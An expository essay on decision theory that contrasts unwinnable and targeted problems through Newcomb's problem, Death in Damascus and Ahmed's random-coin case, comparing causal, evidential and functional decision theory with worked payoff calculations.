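# Problems Every Agent Loses and Problems That Punish One Named Procedure

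## Decision problems, decision theories and two ways to lose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among options when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Philosophers often test its principles on invented cases, and in many of these someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. Critics of a theory point to a case in which its followers do badly, and its defenders answer that the case is unfair. This argument can easily confuse cases in which every agent does badly, whatever it chooses, with cases in which only agents who choose as one particular theory prescribes do badly.

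A decision problem consists of a set of options, a rule that fixes the payoff of each option, and whatever the agent knows about that rule. Writers usually lay it out as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each way the world might be, and a payoff in each cell. Dollar amounts stand for how much the agent values an outcome, so the agent values $2,000 twice as much as $1,000. A decision theory is a general method for working out, from any such problem and the agent's beliefs, which options the agent may rationally take. A procedure is any definite method of choosing, sensible or not.

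Most decision theories share one calculation. For each option, take the value of every outcome it might lead to, weight that value by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the option, and add up the results. The total is the option's expected utility, and the agent should take the option with the highest total. For an option A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

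The difficult term is "P(Sᵢ if A)". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this probability must depend on the option, rather than being just the plain probability of the state. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes a pass more likely. The probability can depend on the option in two ways, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. These two kinds of dependence agree in the student's case but differ once a predictor is involved.

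A predictor correctly forecasts a choice and fixes the payoffs in advance on that basis. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked his readers to imagine a being who had never, so far as they knew, made a wrong prediction about their choices. The being need not be supernatural. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that if the agent is a deterministic computer program, anyone who knows its source code can predict it perfectly. The predictor usually forecasts the choice of the agent who faces the problem, but it can also forecast somebody else's, and the difference between the two sorts of case depends on whose choice the predictor forecasts.

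### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem with a predictor, and Nozick published it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a reliable predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this but not which forecast the predictor made.

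| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing, the lower row, is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates one-boxing. Yet nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000, and nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1 million. Three theories give different accounts of what to do. For the arithmetic, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

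Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent takes the option that would be the best news to learn it had taken. If it learns it took one box, its expected payoff is $990,000, from a 99% chance of $1,000,000. If it learns it took both, its expected payoff is $11,000, from a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000. So the agent takes one box.

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) takes the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent typically finds the opaque box empty.

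Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in that paper, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. The predictor made its forecast by modelling the agent's procedure, so the procedure's output appears in both the forecast and the choice. An FDT agent imagines both changing together, calculates the same expected payoffs as before ($990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two), and takes one box. This requires no signal travelling back in time, just as two working calculators will agree on a sum without either affecting the other. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are similar theories.

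FDT and EDT agree here, but a case known as the smoking lesion separates them. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does no harm and is worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple version of EDT has the agent abstain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused and keep it only for its historical importance, and defenders of EDT have ways of concluding that the agent should smoke. The case still shows that one-boxers can disagree on other problems.

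The obvious argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The philosopher James Joyce gave an influential form of this reply in 1999. On his account, the predictor gives one-boxers better options, and two-boxers at least make the most of their worse ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to her forecast of the act, not to anyone's rationality, so an agent who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever its reasons.

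This argument remains unsettled. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing through a chain of cases. The chain includes a version of the smoking lesion in which the lesion affects the agent's decision rule, then an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the prediction is the same for every participant, and finally the standard problem. The paper challenges one-boxers to name the case at which CDT starts to go wrong. An FDT theorist could answer that CDT goes wrong once the prediction depends on a model of the particular agent.

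### The same loss in two different problems

Both sides in that dispute compare what agents earn. Such a comparison can count for or against a theory only if we know what the problem would have paid other agents. Two very simple problems show how much this can vary.

Somebody has put $100 into one of two closed boxes, Left and Right, and an agent may take one box. Ann follows procedure X, which here leads her to take Left. Ben follows a different procedure and takes Right. Both know the rule that determined which box got the money.

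Suppose first that a perfect predictor forecasts what the agent in front of the boxes will take, and puts the $100 in the other box. Because the predictor is perfect, its forecast also covers the result of any coin the agent might toss.

| Agent | Takes | Forecast of this agent | The $100 is in | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who follows X | Left | Left | Right | $0 |
| Ben, who does not | Right | Right | Left | $0 |

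In a version with one change, the person who places the money works out which box procedure X would pick and puts the $100 in the other one, no matter who is coming to choose.

| Agent | Takes | Output of X | The $100 is in | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who follows X | Left | Left | Right | $0 |
| Ben, who does not | Right | Left | Right | $100 |

Ann's row is the same in both tables. She takes Left, finds it empty, and learns that the money was in Right. Anticipating this and switching would not help her, because if following X led her to Right, then Right would be the output of X and the money would be in Left. She could not tell from her own result which of the two problems she had faced, but she could tell from Ben's.

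The first table shows an unwinnable problem, in which no agent can get the top payoff, whatever procedure it follows. The standard example is Death in Damascus, an old story about a man whom Death meets wherever he flees. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought it into decision theory in 1978. The second table shows a targeted problem, which gives a lower payoff to any agent whose choice matches the output of one specified procedure and a higher payoff to agents who choose differently. A reader can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether any agent would have won.

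The question is about agents rather than options. To apply the test, we keep the rule for placing the money, put a different agent in front of the boxes, and run the rule again. In both problems one box held $100, and Ann could say afterwards that she would have won if she had taken Right. A causal decision theorist would agree both times, because CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed while the choice varies. But in the first problem no agent wins by taking Right, because the predictor expects that choice and the money is in Left.

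If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect instead of 99% accurate, nobody can get the top payoff of $1,001,000, because it goes only to a two-boxer whom the predictor took for a one-boxer. By the letter of the definition, that problem is unwinnable. But critics of CDT object that two-boxers get $1,000 where other agents get $1,000,000, not that they miss the extra thousand. An unwinnable problem can still give some agents far more than others, so calling a problem unwinnable does not by itself excuse every choice in it.

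Targeted problems have also been published, some aimed at a named theory and some at any theory one chooses. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes one with a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it and holds $2,000 if X does not. If X picks the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who does the opposite gets $2,000. If X picks the opaque box, its followers get nothing and the others get $1,000. Either way, followers of X end up $1,000 behind. Skalse notes that the problem is winnable, because a better choice is available and some agents make it. He also notes that whoever sets it up only needs to be able to compute the output of X, not to predict the person choosing.

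### Problems that look at the theory and ignore the choice

Skalse sets aside identity-based problems, which resemble targeted problems but are cruder. In an identity-based problem, the payoff depends on which theory the agent follows, whatever the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if she predicts that the agent follows EDT. A CDT or FDT agent who meets her gets nothing and could not have done better by acting differently.

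This kind of problem differs from the targeted kind in whether the choice affects the payoff. The test question does not separate them, since both have agents who win. Suppose that Ann means to follow X but reaches for the wrong box by accident and takes Right. She gets the $100 in the targeted problem, but she gets nothing if the money goes only to people who do not follow X. A man who has never heard of X and takes Left on a whim loses in the targeted problem, because his choice matches the output of X, but wins in the identity-based one.

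Hardly anyone thinks that an identity-based loss discredits a theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that for any theory, one can describe a problem that rewards people simply for using a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only "fair" problems, informally those in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Targeted problems are awkward because they seem to meet that description. Two people who take the same box get the same amount, whatever theory either of them follows, but the money was placed according to what X would output.

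If a critic counts a loss against a theory whenever some other agent would have won, Ann's empty box counts against X, even though the person who filled the boxes looked up X's answer first and put the money elsewhere. If a defender may dismiss any loss that depends on a forecast, two-boxers never have to account for the missing million. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a better criterion in what they call voluntary loss, where an agent loses money although it could have chosen to lose nothing. Ann's loss is not of that kind, since she paid nothing to choose and left with what she brought. It is still open which losses show that a theory gives bad advice and which show only that someone designed the problem to make it lose.

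## Death in Damascus, 1978: a problem that no choice wins

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides through the night to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death explains that he had looked surprised because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the tale back through a 1933 Somerset Maugham play to versions from the ninth century and probably earlier.

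Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. The book lists a time and a city for each person, who dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. Death compiles it weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, and he knows that his entry is for tomorrow. He would therefore take being in Aleppo as strong evidence that his entry lists Aleppo, and being in Damascus as strong evidence that it lists Damascus. Nothing he does can change the entry. According to a web note, *Death in Damascus – Gibbard and Harper, 1978*, the free draft online does not contain the case, so readers need the published paper.

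The same paper set out an early form of causal decision theory, and the story shows a difficulty in applying it. A CDT agent compares the two cities using his present opinion about what the book says. If he thinks it probably says Aleppo, he has reason to stay in Damascus. But once he expects to stay, he has evidence that the book says Damascus, and then he has reason to go to Aleppo. Harper, who co-wrote the 1978 paper, writes in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022) that staying has the higher causal utility whenever the man thinks he is more likely to go, and going has the higher causal utility whenever he thinks he is more likely to stay.

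### Why neither city is ratifiable

In the 1978 version, Death's predictions are highly reliable but not perfect, so a lucky traveller might survive. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, rule this out by making Death a perfect predictor. They also make the cities unequal, as Reed Richter had done in 1984, by charging the agent $1 for the journey, and they value life at $1,000. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes them easier to compare with Newcomb's problem without changing the reasoning, so here life is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

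| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Only two of these four outcomes can happen. An agent who stays gets $0, and an agent who flees gets −$1,000. The two large sums are what each agent would have received, in the causal sense, by doing the opposite with Death in the same place. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) explains the table for the original case in these terms.

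A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. If the agent is sure she will stay, she is sure that Death is in Damascus, so by the causal calculation staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999,000. If she is sure she will flee, she is sure that Death is in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −$1,000 and staying $1,000,000. Whichever choice she settles on, she prefers the other, so neither is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable for a CDT agent. If she is sure she will take both, she expects the opaque box to be empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000.

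Harper proposed in the 1980s that an agent should maximise causal expected utility among her ratifiable options. That rule doesn't help here, because neither city is ratifiable. It can also recommend a foolish choice when there is a ratifiable option. Harper recounts a case that Andy Egan published in 2007 and credited to Anil Gupta, in which Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would be better off with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, and both would be worst off not smoking. Non-smokers are best off as they are. Only not smoking is ratifiable, yet if Samantha is inclined towards cigars or cigarettes, she has excellent evidence that not smoking would be the worst option for her. The case persuaded Egan to give up ratifiability as a requirement.

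### The point of indifference

If the agent cannot be sure of either choice, she may still be able to settle on a degree of confidence. Let p be the probability she gives to her staying. Because Death forecasts perfectly, p is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. So:

EU(stay) = 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

EU(flee) = 1,000,000 × p − 1,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. If she is more confident than this that she will stay, fleeing looks better, and if less confident, staying looks better.

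At p = 0.5005 she gives herself a 0.5005 chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 0.4995 chance in Damascus. Her life is worth $1,000,000, so the extra 0.001 chance in Aleppo is worth $1,000, which is what the journey there costs. Each city therefore has an expected value of $499,500. But she also knows that an agent in her position always ends up with $0 or −$1,000.

An agent might reach this point by watching her own deliberation. Levinstein and Soares describe an agent who starts 90% sure that she will stay. With the larger figures, she values staying at $100,000 and fleeing at $899,000. She thinks of herself as someone who takes the better option, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She lowers p and calculates again.

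James Joyce argued in a 2012 paper, *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, that she should not act before this process finishes. On his principle, an agent should act on her assessments only if they take into account all the freely available evidence relevant to what her acts are likely to cause. The results of her own calculations are evidence of this kind. Joyce compares an agent who ignores them to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has face down.

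The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who developed this model of deliberation, proves in an appendix to Harper's chapter that the agent reaches the point of indifference if she adjusts her confidence continuously. Fleeing looks better to her when p is above 0.5005, which lowers p, and staying looks better when p is below 0.5005, which raises it, so p always moves toward 0.5005. If she revises her confidence in jumps, she may overshoot. If she became certain at each step that she would do whatever then looked best, p would swing between 0 and 1 forever. But Skyrms shows that an agent who revises in jumps will settle if she shortens them whenever she notices that she has gone back and forth.

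### What the agent does when deliberation stops

Causal decision theorists disagree about what follows. Frank Arntzenius, in a 2008 paper subtitled *Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, starts from the principle that an agent who decides rationally cannot foresee that she will wish she had decided otherwise. An agent at the point of indifference satisfies this principle. Arntzenius tentatively concludes that decision theory determines only how confident she should be, at the end of deliberation, that she will take each action, not which city she should choose. Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action as well as belief.

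Joyce concludes that the agent may go to either city, or let a random process decide, because the two cities have the same expected value. Armendt describes the choice as breaking a tie, or "picking".

The agent could also choose at random, with odds that match her confidence. Levinstein and Soares give her a mental coin that she can weight however she likes. She wants it to land on "stay" with probability 0.5005, because any other weighting gives her a reason to abandon it. If the coin favoured staying by 60 to 40, she would think Death more likely to be in Damascus and would rather flee. They stipulate that Death can predict how the coin will land, although she cannot (a truly random coin would change the problem). She therefore dies whether the coin lands on "stay" or "flee".

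Gibbard doubted in 1992 that an agent has to use such a mixture, because once she has adopted it, she thinks either city or any other mixture would be just as good. Harper thought he had found an argument for it in three equations Joyce wrote for a similar problem, which relate the value of each option to the agent's opinions about what she will decide. Sona Ghosh solved them by computer and got the answer that the agent is certain to choose the mixture. But the equation for the mixture is a weighted average of the other two, so it adds no constraint, and Joyce's equations leave the agent free to pick. They have a whole range of solutions, including one in which she has no chance of choosing the mixture. Ghosh notes that one program gave a solution of that kind when she changed a single coefficient in its thirteenth decimal place.

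### The million nobody can win and the thousand anyone can keep

The test of putting other agents in the same situation gives different answers for the two sums of money at stake.

| Agent | Where Death is | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | Damascus | $0 |
| Always flees | Aleppo | −$1,000 |
| Stays with probability 0.5005 | Wherever she goes | −$499.50 |

No agent gets the $1,000,000, whatever procedure she follows, so we learn nothing about her procedure from her failure to get it. But she can keep the $1,000 by staying where she is. An agent who follows the mixture pays it with probability 0.4995 and loses $499.50 on average. She gets nothing in return, since she dies in Aleppo just as surely as she would have died in Damascus. This is a voluntary loss in roughly Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense, because staying could not have cost her any money. We can therefore still use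 an unwinnable problem to tell good advice from bad.

The average loss of $499.50 is small only because the journey is cheap. If life is worth L and the journey costs c, the agent is indifferent when p = ½ + c/2L, and her average loss is c × (L − c)/2L. If the journey costs $500,000 and life is worth $1,000,000, she stays three-quarters of the time and loses $125,000 on average. No other journey cost gives a larger average loss at that value of life.

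This loss counts against some causal decision theorists more than others. It counts fully against one who tells the agent to use the mixture. Joyce's view always allows her to stay, in which case she loses nothing, so the complaint is only that it also allows her to pay for a useless journey. Arntzenius gives no advice about the journey, and the complaint against him is that an agent about to waste $1,000 needs advice.

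Levinstein and Soares describe another case, Death on Olympus, in which these differences do not matter. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. In their original figures, escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her, and dying on Olympus is worth $1,501 because she gets to talk to the gods. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

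| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, both cities pay more than Olympus, so on any standard version of CDT the agent must not climb. She goes to one of the cities, dies and gets $0. An agent who climbs also meets Death but gets $500. Nobody can get the top payoff of $1,000, but the choice still makes a difference of $500. However, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because one option is worse in every column but pays more to those who take it. A philosopher who is happy to take both boxes can therefore accept this result. The $1,000 journey is more awkward for her, because neither city is better in every column and so she cannot defend fleeing by dominance.

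### Two accounts of the instability

The disagreement is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose a man stays in Damascus and dies there, and we ask what would have happened if he had fled.

| | Where Death would have been | What the man would have got |
|---|---|---|
| Causal answer | Damascus, because Death had already made his forecast | $999,000 |
| Functional answer | Aleppo, because Death would have forecast the other choice | −$1,000 |

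On the causal answer, the man made a mistake, and he would have made one whatever he did. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the discussion site Alignment Forum, interprets Death's warning to mean that whatever we decide will turn out to have been the wrong decision. The instability then comes from his situation, because he is looking for the city where Death is not, and his best evidence about where that is changes every time he makes up his mind.

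Levinstein and Soares think the instability arises because the man imagines going to the other city while the forecast stays the same, when a perfect forecast would have changed too. They recommend FDT, under which an agent's choice and the forecast change together. If her procedure outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and she gets $0. If it outputs "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she gets −$1,000. She stays, and being sure of this gives her no reason to change her mind. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same diagnosis of CDT under the heading "Impossible Interventions". They write that an FDT agent does not imagine that her action today could differ from a sufficiently competent prediction of it made yesterday.

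Death need not simulate the agent for this to work. Levinstein and Soares give the example of Death looking up her location in an appointment book. They say that if the book is reliable, it lists "Damascus" because her procedure outputs "stay". But some successful forecasts don't depend on her procedure. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her decision makes no difference to the forecast.

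An EDT agent would stay too, since learning that she had fled would be worse news by $1,000. Levinstein and Soares think this is the right choice for the wrong reason, and they argue for this using a case called XOR Blackmail. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If t is the probability of an infestation, an FDT agent values paying at −1,001,000t − 1,000(1 − t) and refusing at −1,000,000t. Paying is worse by $1,000 whatever t is, so she refuses.

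Levinstein and Soares admit their theory is incomplete. An agent's procedure is a mathematical function, which gives only one output for a given input. Asking what would happen if it gave a different output means asking about something logically impossible, and nobody has a full theory of how to answer such questions. There is also no general account of when two procedures are similar enough for one to count as a model of the other. They think the answers are clear in the cases they discuss, which is plausible for a perfect predictor, whose forecast can never differ from the choice.

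### The causalist reply

Joyce accepts that the agent will certainly die but denies that this settles which city she should choose. In a later paper, which Harper quotes, he argues that an agent facing a perfect predictor knows that whichever city she chooses, choosing it will cause her death. But this is true only of the city she will actually choose. Going to the other would certainly save her, but until she picks she does not know which city that is. If the cities cost the same to reach, then on the evidence she has when she chooses, each offers her an even chance of survival. When the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, the same reasoning makes the extra thousandth of a chance of survival there worth the money.

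Joyce has a similar reply to the objection that the agent will regret her choice. She will regret it because of beliefs she will acquire by making it, and at the point of indifference she does not yet fully trust those beliefs. Armendt adds that CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs at the time, and he sees no fault in its changing when they change. Joyce is also wary of relying on the strong feeling that some choice in an unstable case is irrational, since psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes in judging actions, and that these mistakes often survive reflection.

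These replies show that an agent can flee without being confused about what causes what. They do not explain why she should ignore the fact, known to her before she sets out, that everyone who pays for the journey dies at the end of it. A causal decision theorist has to say that this fact is irrelevant to what her own journey would cause. Two-boxers say the same about the poverty of other two-boxers, but they can add that they have $1,000 more than they would have had with one box, whatever the forecast. The traveller would have gained by travelling only if Death were in Damascus, and he never is when she travels.

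Some philosophers who work with these models also have doubts. On his blog, Schwarz finds Skyrms's picture of deliberation implausible when someone can predict how the agent's indecision will end, because it has an undecided agent treat what she will do as a matter of chance even though Death already knows. Harper writes that Joyce's arguments are enough to make him consider giving up ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice. But he would still be unwilling to pick either city if the predictor were perfectly reliable.

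## When a random choice escapes the predictor, 1985 to 2026

Death in Damascus is unwinnable because Death can foresee everything the agent might do, including how a coin she flips in her head will land. If she could do something he couldn't foresee, she might survive. Statisticians faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked how well a forecaster could do if events depended on her forecasts.

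### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

Suppose a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain every day. She is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces 0.3, and likewise for her other probabilities. David Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no method that determines each forecast from the past record is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In a comment on the paper in the same journal, Philip Dawid gave a rule that defeats all such methods, under which it rains exactly when the announced probability is below 0.5. If she announces 0.3, it rains and she is off by 0.7, while if she announces 0.8, it stays dry and she is off by 0.8. Even her best choice, 0.5, is off by 0.5, because it stays dry.

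In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes her forecasts can get as close to calibration as she likes in the long run, however the weather turns out. The weather may depend on her method and on all her past forecasts, but not on the number she is about to draw.

A simpler method that Foster published a year later shows why this works. The forecaster divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bands and records how often it rains when her forecast falls in each. She looks for two neighbouring bands, the lower one with more rain than she forecast and the upper one with less. Then she chooses between them at random, with odds that favour the band with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would make the lower band's record worse and the upper band's better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, these effects almost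 cancel on average, so her error grows little whether or not it rains.

Randomising would be useless if the weather responded to the number she actually drew, because it would rain after every draw below one half and stay dry after all others. Likewise, an agent who gives each city an even chance survives half the time if Death knows only those odds, but always dies if he knows which city she will end up in.

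### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed based an objection to CDT on this distinction in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Levinstein and Soares retell his case as Random Coin in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Survival is worth $1,000,000, as before, but travel between the cities is now free. The agent can buy a fair coin for $1. If she buys it, she goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. The coin is truly random, so Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts perfectly where she will go.

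An agent who refuses the coin is certain to die, while one who buys it has an even chance of surviving wherever Death is waiting. On average the buyer gets half of $1,000,000, minus the $1 price, or $499,999.

A CDT agent calculates differently. Let q be the probability she gives to Death being in Damascus. She counts his location as independent of anything she does now, so:

EU(go to Aleppo) = 1,000,000 × q

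EU(stay in Damascus) = 1,000,000 × (1 − q)

EU(buy the coin) = 500,000 − 1 = 499,999

The expected values of going to the two cities add up to $1,000,000, so one of them must be at least $500,000. Whatever the CDT agent believes about Death's location, one city looks at least $1 better than the coin, so she refuses the coin, goes to a city and dies. She would refuse even if the coin cost one cent. An EDT agent takes refusing as proof that she will die, so she would pay anything up to $500,000 for the coin.

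Deliberating longer doesn't change the CDT agent's mind. When she is indifferent between the cities, she values each at $500,000 and still values the coin at $499,999, so she ends up certain that she won't buy it.

She could toss a coin in her head for free, but Death can still foresee how it will land, so Levinstein and Soares call it pseudo-random. They explain in the later version of the paper that if Death could not foresee the result, he would not be the perfect or nearly perfect predictor that the original case was meant to involve.

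| What the agent does | What Death knows in advance | How often she survives | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to either city | Which city | Never | $0 |
| Uses a pseudo-random coin | How it will land | Never | $0 |
| Buys the truly random coin | Only that she will toss it | Half the time | $499,999 |

The coin also has to be fair to work this well. If it sent her to Aleppo 60% of the time, Death could wait there, and she would survive only 40% of the time.

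The problem still meets the definition of unwinnable, because the top payoff of $1,000,000 would go only to someone who refused the coin and still escaped Death, and nobody does that. But in the original story everyone dies, whatever procedure they follow, while here half of those who buy the coin live. The CDT agent knew she could have that chance for $1. Her loss isn't quite voluntary in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense, because the coin might also have sent her to Death, so no option guaranteed that she would lose nothing. She could still have made the loss much less likely. (In their own case, the CDT agent makes the opposite mistake and buys from a predictor at a loss.) The problem isn't a targeted one either, since anyone who refuses the coin dies, whatever theory they follow.

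Levinstein and Soares argue that CDT refuses to buy the coin, and is unstable in the original case, because it ignores the link between the agent's choice and Death's location. An FDT agent buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares direct their objection at the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, and allow that some other version might recommend buying the coin.

### Predictors who foresee how indecision ends

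Much depends on whether Death can predict the agent's mental coin. Harper (1986) assumes that Death can predict which mixture of the two cities an agent will adopt but not where the mixture will send her. If so, an evenly undecided agent already has an unpredictable coin and is right not to pay for another. Schwarz (2017), in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, works through the four combinations of what Death might foresee. He supposes that a CDT agent remains evenly undecided until something breaks the tie.

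| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | $500,000 | $499,999 |
| The coin only | $500,000 | $0 |
| How indecision ends only | $0 | $499,999 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

On this count the CDT agent does better in two of the four cases and worse in only one. But Schwarz doesn't treat remaining undecided as something the EDT agent can choose. If she could, she would choose it in the top two rows, where it would be the best news available, and she would do as well as the CDT agent.

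Ahmed's case is the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision there. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, being undecided is worth the average of what the options are worth. That is wrong if indecision itself has bad effects, such as severe pain. It is also wrong if Death can foresee how indecision will end, because then an undecided agent is certain to die. Being undecided is then worth $0, while the causal calculation values each city at $500,000, so she has reason to stop being undecided. She can't settle on a city, since the other would then look better. If she becomes sure that she will toss the coin, she has no idea where Death is, and going straight to Aleppo looks $1 better than tossing. None of these states is stable, so on Schwarz's account CDT makes no recommendation.

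Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but he finds some appeal in it. Suppose the agent must give up her arms to toss the coin. If she is fairly sure that she will toss it, she thinks Death's location doesn't depend on where she will go. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to give her the same chance of survival as tossing the coin, and she keeps her arms. He suspects people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. That argument fails if no option is rational.

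The argument depends on the agent switching to Aleppo after she becomes confident that she will toss the coin. A Death who predicts perfectly would have foreseen the switch and would be in Aleppo. Schwarz, who supports CDT, can give the two-boxer's answer that Death's location is already fixed by the time she switches. Schwarz also accepts that deciding to toss the coin ranks first among these unstable states by how well an agent in each should expect to do.

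Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) removes the coin and makes Death's accuracy depend on how the agent chooses. Death always foresees how indecision will end, so an undecided agent is certain to die. An agent who simply picks a city has a 40% chance of living, because he is right about her only 60% of the time. Yet once she has picked Aleppo, she thinks Damascus would have given her a 60% chance. Schwarz is tempted to say that she should pick a city anyway, because she knows she would have the same complaint if she picked Damascus, and indecision is much worse.

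He also considers saying that every option is forbidden, that decision theory has no verdict, that it is indeterminate what the agent may do, or that a backup rule should choose among unstable options, but he doesn't settle on any of these. He does not want to limit decision theory to beliefs about what one will do, because he wants it to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. That limit would not avoid every difficulty either. He imagines a case in which Death's sister is watching and will kill the agent at once if she ends her deliberation unsure of what she will do.

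A commenter whom Schwarz calls Dmitri objected that such problems do have a stable solution. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous processes have a point they leave unchanged, ensures that there is one however we list the options. If we add "remain undecided" to the list and count it as certain death, the only stable state gives that option no probability and each city a probability of one half. But an agent in that state is undecided between the cities, so the theory both requires indecision and forbids it. Dmitri concludes that defenders of deliberation should not treat indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees that it isn't one, but he thinks it can still be the solution to a problem. Any account that allows this must consider that a predictor might punish indecision.

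### Does Death's ability make sense?

In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu (2018) defends the CDT agent who refuses to buy the coin. Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation and defends it against the objection that the coin cannot land heads or tails if she doesn't buy it, on the grounds that the merchant could toss it anyway. But he disputes that buying the coin is the only rational choice.

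Lu's main objection is that Death must be able to predict the end of the agent's deliberation but not a coin toss, and Lu can find no good explanation of how Death does this. Death might have built a statistical model from her past behaviour, but she meets Death only once, so the model has no earlier case to learn from, and the meeting itself may change what she does. Or Death might simulate her reasoning step by step. Lu thinks this would take Death only to the point where she is indifferent between the cities. What she does after that looks random even to her, so a perfect simulation of her deliberation would not reveal it.

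The objection to statistical models is reasonable, but the one to simulation is weaker. Something in the agent's head breaks the tie, and that process may follow fixed laws even if she cannot observe it. If it does, a simulation that included the process would predict the result. Lu's argument works if the process is truly random, but then the agent already has a free coin that Death can't predict, and the case is no longer Ahmed's.

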